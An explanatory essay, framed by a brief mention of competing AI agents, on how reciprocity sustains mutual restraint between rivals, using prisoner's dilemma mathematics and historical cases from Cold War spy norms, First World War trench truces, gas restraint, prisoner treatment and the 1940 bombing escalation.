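# Mutual Restraint Between Competing AI Agents: How Reciprocity Sustains It and Mistaken Blame Undoes It

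## What is reciprocal restraint, and when is it rational?

Reciprocal restraint is when each of two rivals holds back from a harmful action that would bring it an immediate advantage, because it expects the other to return restraint but retaliate against harm. It requires no treaty or goodwill. Historians have seen it in the informal truces between opposing trenches in the First World War, and biologists have tested for it in songbirds. Researchers now also look for it in AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by acting in software or in the world.

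The American and Russian intelligence services had an unwritten agreement not to kill each other's spies or put them on trial, according to *Honor Among Spies* in the Los Angeles Times. Each country deported the spies it caught, often quietly, and retired officers could travel on business to places where they had once spied. Then, on October 29, 1996, the FBI arrested Vladimir Galkin, a retired Soviet KGB officer, as he arrived in New York on his way to a trade show. Prosecutors accused him of offering $30,000 in 1990 and 1991 for reports on an American missile defence programme. Russian intelligence officials hinted that Moscow might arrest former American intelligence staff then visiting Russia, as the Jamestown Foundation reported in *Moscow Again Demands Release of Former Spy*, and a former senior KGB officer pointed to retired CIA officials working in Russian archives. About two weeks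 after the arrest, the Justice Department dropped the charges. The CIA's director had pressed for this, fearing for retired CIA officers on private visits to Russia, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. Drops Charges Against Ex-Kgb Agent*. Galkin openly admitted what he had done once he was free, so the United States had given up a winnable case to protect its own retirees.

### The prisoner's dilemma

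The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of this situation in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Here, to defect is to harm the other player, and to cooperate is to refrain from doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other.

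The payoffs below are the ones the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard. Player A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a letter. T, the temptation, is the 5 points for defecting alone. R, the reward, is the 3 points each player gets when both cooperate. P, the punishment, is the 1 point each gets when both defect, and S, the "sucker" payoff, is the 0 for cooperating alone. For the two spy services, T would be jailing the other side's veterans while one's own travel safely, and R would be everybody travelling safely. The problem comes from the order T > R > P > S, and the exact numbers are only illustrative.

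Suppose the two meet once. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and for B too, so both defect and get 1 each, though both cooperating would have given them 3 each. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Promising to cooperate would not change this, since each would still get more by breaking the promise.

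Most treatments add the condition 2R > T + S, which means that two players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. These payoffs satisfy it, since 6 > 5. Taking turns would earn each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

### What repetition changes

In a repeated game the same players face the same choice many times and can react to what happened before. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, sum up the mechanism as "If I cooperate now, you may cooperate later." Whether that prospect outweighs the temptation to defect depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. δ can represent either patience or the probability that there will be a next round, and the mathematics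 is the same. If it is the probability of a next round, the players can expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds in total. A payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).

Take a rival that uses permanent punishment: it cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for ever. (John Nash described this strategy in his comments on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report.) A player who always cooperates with such a rival collects R/(1 − δ). A player who defects collects T once and then P in every later round, because cooperating with a permanent defector would only bring S. Cooperation is at least as good when

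R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round. If δ is the chance of meeting again, restraint is rational when the players can expect at least two meetings.

Tit for tat is a milder strategy. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last observed move, so an offender who goes back to cooperating suffers for only one round. That creates a new temptation, which is to defect once, take the punishment and return to cooperation. Over the two rounds in question this brings T + δS, where steady cooperation would have brought R + δR. The lapse does not pay when

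δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

Now the players must expect at least three meetings. Tit for tat looks back only one move, so one of three plans is always a best reply to it: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between the two. Alternating repeats the single lapse, and it beats constant cooperation under the same condition. The total value of each plan at three levels of δ is as follows.

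| Plan against tit for tat | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Always defect | 5.7 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 6.0 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

At a discount factor of 0.6, the threat of permanent punishment would deter a selfish rival from defecting, but tit for tat would not. Because tit for tat forgives, it requires a rival that gives more weight to future payoffs.

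Retaliating under tit for tat can also leave the victim worse off. Suppose both sides play tit for tat and one defects once, unprovoked. If the victim retaliates as the strategy prescribes, the two will then take turns defecting. When δ is above 2/3, the victim would do better to let the defection pass, but this is also the range in which tit for tat is supposed to deter. Game theorists call a pair of strategies subgame perfect if following them is in each player's interest whatever has happened before. Permanent punishment is subgame perfect when δ is at least 1/2, since defecting is the best reply to a rival who will defect forever. Tit for tat generally isn't, so its deterrent effect depends on the rival believing that the victim will retaliate even when it would do better not to.

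Cooperation can also break down when both players know which round is the last. If it is round 100, neither player can be punished for defecting in it, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Real people seldom behave like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except near the end. One explanation is that backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other is rational. If a player even slightly suspects that the rival plays tit for tat, it can be worthwhile to cooperate until the last few rounds.

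Both thresholds show only whether restraint can last once it exists, not whether it will arise. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at any value of δ, because neither can gain by being the only one to hold back. The thresholds also don't show that tit for tat is the best strategy, since how well a strategy does depends on who else is playing. Tit for tat owes much of its fame to winning both of the computer tournaments Axelrod ran around 1980, but it finished fourteenth out of fifty in a later tournament closely modelled on his. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* cites a 2024 analysis of 45,600 tournaments in which Axelrod's rules for success did not generalise.

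### What the logic requires in practice

The model assumes several conditions that real rivals have to meet themselves. They must expect to stay in contact, or δ is too low for restraint to be rational. Each must recognise the other from one meeting to the next. A victim must notice the harm and blame the right party. Retaliation must hurt the offender enough to outweigh the gain from the offence, and it must be able to stop, because otherwise the first offence, even an accidental one, ends the arrangement permanently.

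Restraint depends heavily on how reliably defections are detected and blamed on the right player. Suppose a tit-for-tat player catches and correctly blames only a fraction q of defections. A single lapse still gains 2 points, but the expected loss in the next round shrinks from 3δ to 3qδ. Restraint then requires δ ≥ 2/(3q). If q is below two thirds, no amount of patience will sustain restraint with these payoffs.

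A field experiment on birds illustrates most of these requirements. Male songbirds with adjoining territories often react less to a neighbour's song than to a stranger's. Godard (1993), in *Tit for tat among neighboring hooded warblers*, tested whether this tolerance depends on the neighbour's good behaviour. She played a neighbour's song from a loudspeaker near the shared boundary and recorded how strongly the resident male reacted. She then simulated an intrusion by playing songs twice deep inside his territory, using the same neighbour's songs in one treatment and a stranger's in the other. At least 45 minutes later she repeated the boundary test. Among the ten males in the final analysis, a simulated intrusion by the neighbour raised all seven measures of aggression towards that neighbour at the boundary. An intrusion by a stranger raised only three of them, and by much less. The males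 had noticed the intrusion, recognised the singer and directed their response at him. Godard didn't test forgiveness directly, though she noticed no heightened conflict on the following days. The later study *Good neighbour, bad neighbour* found the same selective retaliation in resident song sparrows, although birds that live side by side all year might be expected to be more lenient than migratory warblers.

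### Other reasons for holding back

Two rivals may leave each other alone for reasons other than reciprocity. A rival may think an attack is wrong, be forbidden by law to attack, or be unable to carry it out. The attack may also have no military use, in which case T is no greater than R and the rival is not tempted to attack. Godard concedes that her warblers could likewise have nothing to gain. If the boundary already lies where a larger territory would not be worth the effort of defending it, a bird gives up nothing by respecting it. She did not measure that effort or the benefits of more territory.

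Reciprocal restraint differs from other kinds of restraint because it changes when the other side's behavior changes. A reciprocator stops holding back after an attack, whereas a player with a firm moral objection continues to hold back, and a rival who discovers this can take 5 points every round and leave that player with 0. We can therefore tell whether restraint is reciprocal by looking at what happens after a breach, as Godard did with her loudspeaker.

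States often restrain themselves for mixed reasons, so it is hard to tell from the record how much reciprocity mattered. In Masters and Devine's *Are Cold War Spy-Craft Norms Fading?*, the CIA veteran Jack Devine describes a "gentlemen's agreement" under which American and Russian services did not physically attack each other. He adds that self-imposed norms constrained both countries more than the agreement did, and that after a Senate inquiry in the 1970s the CIA could not assassinate anyone, whatever Moscow did. Either the agreement or these norms could explain the absence of killings. The Galkin affair is better evidence of reciprocity, because the United States had legal grounds to prosecute him. The FBI considered him a wanted felon, but the charges were dropped after Russia threatened to respond in kind.

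Law and reciprocity can also support each other. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) argues that treaties on conduct in war work largely by giving the parties reason to enforce them through reciprocity, and that this effect is stronger when both warring sides have ratified the treaty. On this account, a treaty helps define what counts as a defection, and much of the compliance comes from fear of retaliation.

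### Four kinds of error

So far we have assumed that each player does what it intends to do and that the other sees it correctly. Either assumption can fail, which is why some strategies forgive some offences.

An **execution error** occurs when a player does something other than what it intended. A government can make one when one office breaks a truce that another wants to keep. Galkin's arrest was officially explained this way, as a miscommunication between the FBI and the CIA. That explanation has a weakness, because the Justice Department (1996) stated that the CIA had known of the planned arrest, had raised concerns and in the end had not objected. But The Spokesman-Review reported that lower-level officials gave that approval without their director's knowledge.

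A **misattribution of intent** is mistaking an accident or side effect for a deliberate attack. When the U.S. arrested Galkin, a former KGB agent, Russia regarded the arrest as a violation of an unwritten code of honour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-KGB Agent Detained by U.S. Returns to Moscow*. Galkin blamed bureaucratic incompetence. If he was right, Russia was threatening to punish a decision that the U.S. government as a whole had never made.

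In a **perception error**, one side misreads the other's move. For example, a player may be unable to observe its rival's move and have to infer it from its own payoff, which varies with luck. If the rival defects, the payoff should be 0, but a lucky draw could lift it close to 3 and lead the player to conclude that the rival cooperated. Bad luck in a round of mutual cooperation can cause the opposite mistake, and the player then retaliates against a rival that cooperated.

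In a **misattribution of source**, the harm is real but the victim blames a party that did not cause it. Godard's warblers made this error. The intruder was a loudspeaker, and before each boundary test Godard waited until the real neighbour was silent. The neighbour had not crossed the boundary, yet the resident became more aggressive towards his song. Godard staged the intrusion only to measure the response. Staging such an act so that a third party takes the blame is a false flag. If the victim retaliates reliably, a false flag can start a fight between two sides that had both kept the peace.

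## When have enemies kept to mutual restraint?

The most famous case of restraint between enemies occurred on the Western Front in the First World War. A British officer touring the trenches was astonished to see German soldiers walking about within rifle range while the British troops opposite ignored them. People at the time called this "live and let live". The sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed the practice in a 1980 book, using diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of Britain's 57 divisions. Axelrod, in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, used Ashworth's material to argue that the soldiers were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

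### Live and let live

The players in Axelrod's account are battalions of about a thousand men, facing each other across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. Killing enemy soldiers improved a battalion's chances if its commanders later ordered a major battle there, so at any moment each side did better by shooting. Both sides still preferred mutual quiet to mutual shooting, but their generals did not. Allied headquarters counted equal losses as a gain because they expected Germany to run out of men first.

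Many truces began at mealtimes. In November 1914 both armies sent men to fetch rations after dark at about the same hour, and the front went quiet while they did. Heavy rain also stopped the fighting in places, and sometimes the quiet continued after the rain ended. Soldiers arranged some early truces by shouting to the other side, but commanders court-martialled several men and punished whole battalions, so the truces that lasted were unspoken. In the summer of 1915 a British soldier remarked that it would be easy to shell the road behind the German trenches, which must be crowded with ration wagons, but that the Germans would then stop the British from getting their own rations.

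The soldiers fired predictably because they had to look aggressive to their own headquarters and harmless to the enemy. One British gun fired at the same spot every evening at seven, so punctually that some Germans crept out beforehand to watch the shell burst. On another part of the front, a British colonel worked out the German artillery's timetable within a day or two. Because he knew when the shelling would stop, he walked about under bombardment, which alarmed visiting staff officers.

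A deliberate miss is easy to mistake for bad aim, and soldiers had no reason to appease an enemy who couldn't shoot straight. Both sides therefore showed that they could hit what they wanted. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and gunners now and then placed a few shells very accurately.

When one side went too far, the other often returned two or three shots for each one it received, a harsher response than tit for tat. A British officer wrote that his men didn't fire their rifle grenades unless the Germans became particularly noisy, since three came back for every one they sent. Axelrod thinks these exchanges usually died down because the side that started them chose not to escalate again, and because many of the shots missed.

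The artillery threatened the truce because gunners sat further back, where the enemy could not easily hit them, and so had less reason to keep the peace. The infantry tried to win over their own artillery observers with gifts of food and asked new ones not to start trouble. Once, British and German soldiers were standing in the open on their parapets when a salvo of German shells landed. Nobody was hurt, but both sides took cover. A German then climbed back up and shouted, "We are very sorry about that; we hope no one was hurt." He blamed the Prussian artillery, letting the British know that his own Saxon unit had not broken the truce.

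The truces also had to survive troop rotations. About every eight days, a battalion swapped places with one behind the line, and newcomers who did not know the local rules could easily break them. The departing troops therefore explained the arrangement to their replacements. A truce could then outlast any soldier's stay, since the enemy was dealing with whoever held that stretch of trench.

Headquarters had trouble stopping the truces because it could not tell who was shooting to kill. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent in a piece whenever its superiors wanted proof of a patrol. Raids were much harder to fake. Between ten and two hundred men attacked an enemy trench with orders to kill or capture its occupants, and they came back with either prisoners or casualties. Headquarters could also order a raid in reply to an enemy raid, so the men in the trenches could no longer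 let a quarrel die down. After each raid, neither side knew whether another was coming. British commanders had first adopted raiding to show the French that they were doing their share of the fighting, and they did not fully realise that it was ending the truces.

In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) dispute that the model explains this history. Ashworth estimated that truces held only about a quarter of the time, and they arose overwhelmingly between ordinary units rather than elite ones. Breaches were common even before the raids, although two players who follow tit for tat without error should never have any. Many truces collapsed because of friction within an army or because one side had started tunnelling under the other. The model also leaves out the moral obligations that soldiers came to feel towards the men opposite. These are good objections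 to the prisoner's dilemma as a complete account, but weaker objections to the idea that reciprocity sustained the truces. Northcott and Alexandrova note that the soldiers and Ashworth thought reciprocity too obvious to need much discussion.

Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, argues that the soldiers were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire immediately reduced their risks. In a shorter piece for Good Authority, he points out that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get men to shoot. If he is right, the generals were tempted to defect, while ordinary soldiers felt little temptation. But fear and reciprocity are hard to separate here, because much of the danger in shooting came from enemy retaliation. Soldiers left the enemy's ration wagons alone, for example, because they feared losing their own food in return.

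### Poison gas in the Second World War

Unlike in the trenches, governments made the decisions about gas, and a treaty covered the weapon. Both sides had used gas heavily in the First World War. Germany released chlorine from cylinders in April 1915 and argued that this did not break an existing ban on gas projectiles, according to Morrow's draft book chapters for a New York University seminar, IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed that loophole by prohibiting any use of chemical weapons in war, but not owning them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union ratified it on the understanding that they could reply in kind. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany exchanged assurances that they would observe it. The main European powers then fought for almost six years with large stocks of gas at hand, and apart from a few isolated or disputed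 incidents, none of them used it against another.

Enemies in the Second World War also threatened each other with retaliation for using gas. On 10 May 1942, after Soviet warnings that Germany might turn to gas on the Eastern Front, Winston Churchill announced that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would treat it as an attack on itself and use its air power to spread gas over military targets in Germany. In June 1943 Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States would never use gas first and would retaliate in kind if its enemies did. The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975, so a treaty obligation cannot account for its restraint.

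Fear of retaliation influenced some decisions. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military staff for a cold-blooded study of using gas on Germany. They advised against it, partly because Germany could reply against British cities. They also thought gas would slow down the Allied armies in France, a reason unrelated to reciprocity. The German chemist Otto Ambros reportedly told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make nerve gas too. Germany may therefore have held back partly out of fear of a weapon the Allies did not have.

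Other explanations are also plausible. Gas suited static fronts better than fast-moving ones, Germany's army depended on horses that were hard to protect, and the political scientist Jeffrey Legro mainly credits the armed forces' own habits and doctrines. But none of these powers had given up gas on principle. The Nazi government murdered millions of people in gas chambers. Italy had gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s despite having ratified the Protocol, and Japan used gas extensively against China from 1937. China had no chemical weapons, according to the IILJ draft. None of the victims in these cases could respond in kind, which fits the view that the prospect of retaliation mattered.

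The most dangerous moment came by accident. On 2 December 1943 German aircraft bombed Bari, an Italian port that supplied the Allied armies, and sank 17 ships. One of them, the American freighter *John Harvey*, was secretly carrying about 2,000 mustard gas bombs, which the Allies wanted nearby in case Germany used gas first. The mustard mixed with the oil floating in the harbour. The men aboard who knew about the cargo had died, so doctors treated the survivors for shock and exposure and left many of them in contaminated clothes. More than 600 military personnel suffered mustard injuries, and more than 80 of them died, as did an unknown number of civilians.

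To a doctor in Bari, this looked very much like a German gas attack, and Stewart Alexander, an American medical officer sent to investigate, had to consider that possibility. He mapped where the victims had been when the ships went down, and the pattern pointed to the *John Harvey*. A diver then brought up fragments of an American bomb casing from the harbour floor, so the Allies knew the source of the gas before anyone retaliated for it.

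Germany might also have taken the cargo as proof that the Allies were planning to use gas first. The Allies initially kept the disaster secret. In February 1944 the American chiefs of staff admitted the accident and repeated that the United States would use gas only in retaliation. The gas had not harmed any German troops, which helped because Germany had nothing to avenge. Bari is therefore better evidence that the Allies could investigate before retaliating than that Germany could forgive.

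### Do enemies generally match each other's conduct?

To find out how typical such cases are, Morrow compared how states behaved in interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each observation describes how one state treated one enemy on one of nine issues, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. The issues include gas, aerial bombing, civilians, prisoners, the wounded and conduct at sea. Morrow and his research assistants read histories of each war and rated how serious and how frequent the violations were, each on a four-point scale. He then combined the two ratings into four levels of compliance. Of 947 combined ratings, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% what he calls noncompliance, meaning frequent major violations.

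The two sides of a war tended to behave alike. Morrow's comparison has 1,066 entries, counting each pair of enemies once from each side. Both sides had the same level of compliance in 580 entries, and they differed by more than one level in only 76. Some of this similarity could arise because a very bloody war might make both sides behave badly, but the link between the two sides' conduct remains when Morrow's statistical model allows for the intensity of the war, the balance of power, the type of government and the issue.

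The timing also suggests reciprocity. Once one side had committed its first violation on an issue, there was almost a five-in-six chance that the other would commit one within five days. In contrast, only about 15% of sides committed a first violation in the first month of a war when the enemy had not already done so. Morrow acknowledges that he has dates for first violations but no full list of later ones, so he cannot trace the back-and-forth. He also cannot show that the second violation was meant as retaliation, or say how often reciprocity succeeded, because when both sides obeyed a rule throughout a war, each may have feared the other's response, or neither may have wanted to break the rule.

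Restraint that does not depend on the enemy's behaviour is rare in war. Morrow found few pairs in which one side largely complied while the other committed frequent major violations. In some of these, the complying side had no real means of retaliating, for example because it had hardly any aircraft. It seemed to have consciously decided not to retaliate in only seven cases, all concerning the treatment of the wounded.

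### Why ratification by both sides matters

When both enemies have ratified the relevant treaty, they tend to comply with it better and retaliate more strongly against violations. Morrow explains both patterns by the treaty's role in defining what counts as a defection. When both sides have publicly accepted the same rule, each can predict how the other will respond to a breach. That makes a breach less attractive and the response stronger when one occurs.

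*Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) finds a similar structure in the law of war itself. The rules developed as obligations between parties that had made parallel commitments, and they let a party stop observing them if the other side broke them. On this view, law and reciprocity are not competing explanations of restraint, because the threat to stop complying was already part of the law.

In Morrow's model, joint ratification had a much clearer effect on retaliation than on compliance. Responses were between 28% and 162% stronger under joint ratification than in other cases, while compliance improved noticeably but modestly. Compliance improved most on issues such as prisoners and civilians, where individual soldiers have many chances to break the rules on their own. On issues such as gas and naval warfare, where they have few, joint ratification mainly discouraged the first violation.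 Both sides complied fully in 57% of those cases when both had ratified and in 37% when neither had, but joint ratification no longer improved compliance once a violation had occurred. Before adjusting for other factors, Morrow found that the two sides' conduct matched about as closely when neither had ratified as when both had, and least closely when only one had.

Ratification may also be a sign of good intentions more than a cause of good behaviour. States that plan to mistreat prisoners have a reason to stay out of a treaty on prisoners. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's finished book, Chilton takes the theory to mean that ratifying reveals what a state wants but does not change it. He adds that ratification now reveals less because nearly every country has ratified the main conventions. Still, law seems to have some effect of its own on democracies. Morrow found that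 democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, while ratification made no difference to the conduct of other states. He suggests that democratic leaders suffer politically at home for breaking a public commitment.

Restraint depended on the issue at least as much as on anything else. It held best for gas and worst for the treatment of civilians. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders supply it, so a gas attack is almost certainly a decision from above. Any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian, and the enemy then has to guess whether he was following orders. Morrow calls this uncertainty noise. Civilians also usually have no way to retaliate.

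### Rules for prisoners of war

It is especially hard to tell whether an enemy is following the rules on prisoners, and Morrow (2001), in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*, explains those rules as a response to that problem. A government can't see how the enemy is treating its captured soldiers. In the Second World War, Japan refused the Red Cross access to Allied prisoners taken in the first months of the Pacific war, and their governments took months or even years to learn how badly Japan was treating them. Prisoners can also die without anyone having broken the rules, as when American submarine crews sank Japanese ships without knowing that American prisoners were aboard.

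If each side answered every reported abuse, false reports and accidents could start a feud. Morrow argues that it is rational instead to agree on a clear standard, ignore small departures from it and respond only to large ones. Those responses have to be harsher, because offenders will often go unpunished. With the payoffs from the previous section, a defection gains 2 points. If the victim punishes only a fraction q of defections, the offender must lose at least 2/(qδ) points in the next round for the punishment to deter. With δ at 0.8, that is 2.5 points if punishment is certain and 5 points if half of all defections go unanswered. One round of tit for tat takes away only 3 points. This may help explain the three-for-one retaliation in the trenches, although the soldiers did not calculate it this way.

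The treaties also have a neutral country or the Red Cross, rather than the warring states, inspect the camps, list the prisoners and carry their mail. This works in a camp but not on the battlefield, where a soldier is in most danger between raising his hands and reaching a holding area. Even well-disciplined armies have men who shoot prisoners out of revenge or stress, or to avoid guarding them. If the other army retaliates against whichever enemy soldiers it can reach, the killing spreads. The treaties therefore make each army responsible for punishing its own men, since it is more likely than the enemy to know who did what and can punish that person directly. Many offenders still go unpunished, but when an army visibly disciplines its soldiers, the enemy has some reason to believe that a killing was not policy.

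Restraint sometimes survived retaliation. After the Dieppe raid of 1942, Germany learned that Canadian troops had broken the rules by tying the hands of German prisoners during the fighting. It responded by tying the hands of Commonwealth prisoners, and Britain then did the same to German prisoners. The dispute did not lead to widespread killing of prisoners, and the figures in Morrow show that overall death rates on that front stayed far below those elsewhere.

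| Prisoners | Held by | Died in captivity |
|---|---|---|
| German | United States and Commonwealth | under 1% |
| American and Commonwealth | Germany | 4% |
| American and Commonwealth | Japan | 27% |
| German | Soviet Union | 15–33% |
| Soviet | Germany | around 60% |

Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had joined the 1929 convention on prisoners, so the table fits Morrow's theory. But it is weak evidence for the theory, because ideology, law and conviction also affected how prisoners were treated in this war. Nazi Germany regarded Soviet prisoners as racially inferior and treated them with murderous brutality, and a Soviet signature probably would not have saved most of them. Japan taught its soldiers that surrender was a disgrace, which also shaped how it treated those who surrendered to it. The United States generally followed the rules with the few Japanese soldiers it took prisoner,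 even though Japan did not follow them.

### What the cases have in common

Restraint held best where each side could hurt the other in the same way. Ration parties on both sides used exposed roads, London and Berlin were both within reach of bombers carrying gas, and Germany and the Western Allies held each other's soldiers prisoner. Reciprocity offers little protection to a side that cannot retaliate. Morrow's data include at least eleven cases in which a state committed serious violations early in a war and would have gained from them even if the victim had replied in kind. One was Japan's use of gas against China, which had none.

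The forbidden act also has to be easy to recognise. "No gas" is a simpler rule than "not too much gas", and a shell that lands in the same place every evening is easy to tell from one aimed to kill. Whoever agrees to hold back must also control the people or weapons involved. The trench truces ended when battalions could no longer decide whether to attack, and the rules on prisoners are weakest where a single angry soldier can break them.

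Finally, enemies need a way to answer one breach without abandoning every other limit. Morrow found little sign that states answered violations on one issue with violations on another, and the restraint on gas survived while both sides were bombing cities and sinking merchant ships. The enemies in these cases did not need to trust each other or even to stop fighting.

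## How has mutual restraint between enemies broken down?

Britain and Germany entered the Second World War with limits on gas, bombing and submarine attacks, and only the limit on gas survived. No treaty covered bombing, but when war broke out the two governments agreed not to bomb civilians or undefended towns, and they largely kept to this for about nine months.

Britain and Germany both had practical reasons to limit their bombing early in the Second World War. The British War Cabinet held back from bombing the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because it feared being blamed for starting indiscriminate bombing and expected German raids on England in return, according to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a volume of papers on war and civilians. The German air force had orders to spare homes and factories in the Low Countries unless it had pressing reasons to hit them, because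 Germany wanted to protect the Ruhr from retaliation and hoped to use the factories it captured. When the German air force attacked military targets in Britain on 16 March 1940, Britain's Royal Air Force responded by raiding a German naval air base.

Accidents and mistaken blame do not explain the most important decision in the breakdown, which Britain made in May. A popular account says they destroyed the arrangement, and the events it describes did take place. German aircraft bombed a German city by mistake, and Germany accused its enemies. Then stray German bombs fell on London, Britain bombed Berlin, and Germany began bombing London in earnest.

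### Freiburg, 10 May 1940

On the first afternoon of Germany's offensive in the west, bombs killed 57 people, 22 of them children, in Freiburg, a German city near the French border. The German government blamed enemy aircraft. In 1947 the Baden state chancellery announced that Hitler had ordered the raid. *Der Luftangriff auf Freiburg am 10. Mai 1940* (Hoch, 1956) showed that both accounts were false.

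Three Heinkel bombers had left Landsberg in Bavaria to attack an airfield in eastern France. Their leader, whom Hoch calls Lieutenant S., lost the rest of his squadron in cloud over the Black Forest. Through a gap he saw a large town with an airfield, mistook it for his target and bombed it. His commander later worked out that the flight home had been too short to have started at Dijon but was about the right length for a flight from Freiburg.

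German officers knew within hours that their own aircraft had bombed the city. Observers on a hill outside it had recognised the Heinkels and seen the German crosses through field glasses. At about five o'clock the regional air command reported this to Luftwaffe headquarters, adding that the timing ruled out the one French aircraft under suspicion. Within a week, specialists had also traced an unexploded bomb to Landsberg. Ground crews had reattached its whistle with screws, a repair that pointed to three airfields, and of those only Landsberg had sent up bombers at the right time.

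Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, was at first furious at the embarrassment, but late that evening he was delighted when the radio blamed the enemy. The official news agency threatened to answer any further planned raid on German civilians by sending five times as many aircraft to attack a British or French city. German propaganda first accused the French and later the RAF. In December, Hitler was still citing Freiburg as the start of Britain's air war on civilians.

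The accusation did not set off a cycle of retaliation. Germany carried out its threat only much later, and in one communiqué it dated the start of the reprisals to 8 August. Britain and France had no attack to avenge, since the bombs had fallen on Germans. The false story may have made later attacks on British cities easier to justify to the German public, but it cannot explain why Britain began bombing the Ruhr five days after Freiburg.

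### The British decision of 15 May

British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach, in western Germany, on the night of 11–12 May. This may have been an accident, or Bomber Command may have acted without permission. British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach again, as well as Aachen, on the night of 14–15 May. On 15 May the War Cabinet approved a bombing offensive against Germany, starting with the Ruhr.

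*Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* reports that, according to British cabinet files, the cabinet made this decision because Germany was about to reach the French Channel coast. Many people have instead taken the decision as a reply to the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May. The volume quotes the legal writer Eberhard Spetzler, who describes the decision as carrying out a plan that Britain had made long before.

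Churchill's change of mind fits this account. On 7 May he had opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany was stronger in the air. Eight days later he was prime minister and the Allied front in France was collapsing. Germany was no weaker in the air, but Britain now had less reason to preserve the limit on bombing. In the repeated game, restraint is worthwhile because it preserves mutual restraint in future rounds, and those rounds matter little to a side that may lose the war within weeks.

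The bombing of Rotterdam could still have influenced the decision. The cabinet had worried about being blamed for starting indiscriminate bombing, and the destruction of a Dutch city made that blame less likely. Historians also disagree about whether the earlier German attacks on Warsaw and Rotterdam were legitimate attacks on defended cities or terror raids, so it is not obvious which side broke the rule first. The cabinet files are good evidence of what prompted the British decision, but they do not resolve this disagreement.

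The rule was also hard to keep once bombers attacked industry at night. The RAF had switched mainly to night bombing after heavy losses in daylight in December 1939, but its crews could not bomb precisely in the dark. An order to attack factories in the Ruhr therefore put nearby homes at risk, and people on the ground could not tell bombs that had missed a factory from a deliberate attack on their neighbourhood.

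Germany did not retaliate immediately. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) notes that the Luftwaffe kept supporting the army until France fell, apart from four days of raids on aircraft factories in Paris and fuel stores in Marseille. Hitler reportedly thought that someone in Britain had lost his head during the battle, or that the RAF had acted on its own. If he believed this of the raids after 15 May, he mistook deliberate attacks for accidents, which helped to delay escalation. But later in May he ordered an air war against Britain that was to open with what *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* translates as a "retaliatory act of annihilation". Germany may therefore have been postponing retaliation while its bombers were busy in France.

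### London and Berlin

On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers sent to attack aircraft factories and oil refineries about 20 miles east of London bombed the capital by mistake, killing four people. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, and he sent the crews to the infantry as punishment. The next day Churchill called for retaliation, and about 100 British bombers set out for Berlin. More raids on Berlin followed. On 4 September Hitler publicly promised to answer them many times over, and on 7 September the Luftwaffe began the mass attacks on London that became known as the Blitz.

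Here an accident did come immediately before an escalation. If Churchill believed that Hitler had ordered the bombing of London, he misattributed intent. But Legro finds reasons to doubt that Churchill believed this. A raid by twelve aircraft that did light damage was an unlikely way to open a campaign against a capital. On 20 July, Churchill had also asked about bombing Berlin, with 1 September as the planning date, and he discussed the idea again with the head of Bomber Command on 17 August. The July plan does not prove that he meant to attack regardless, because he presented it as a way to answer German raids on London. The claim that British codebreakers had already told him of Hitler's ban is weaker evidence still, since it rests on a single uncorroborated interview.

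Another theory is that Churchill bombed Berlin to provoke Germany into attacking London instead of the RAF's fighter airfields. The Luftwaffe did switch targets, which relieved the airfields, but there is little direct evidence that Churchill planned this. Britain's fighter force was also in much less trouble on 24 August than it would be two weeks later.

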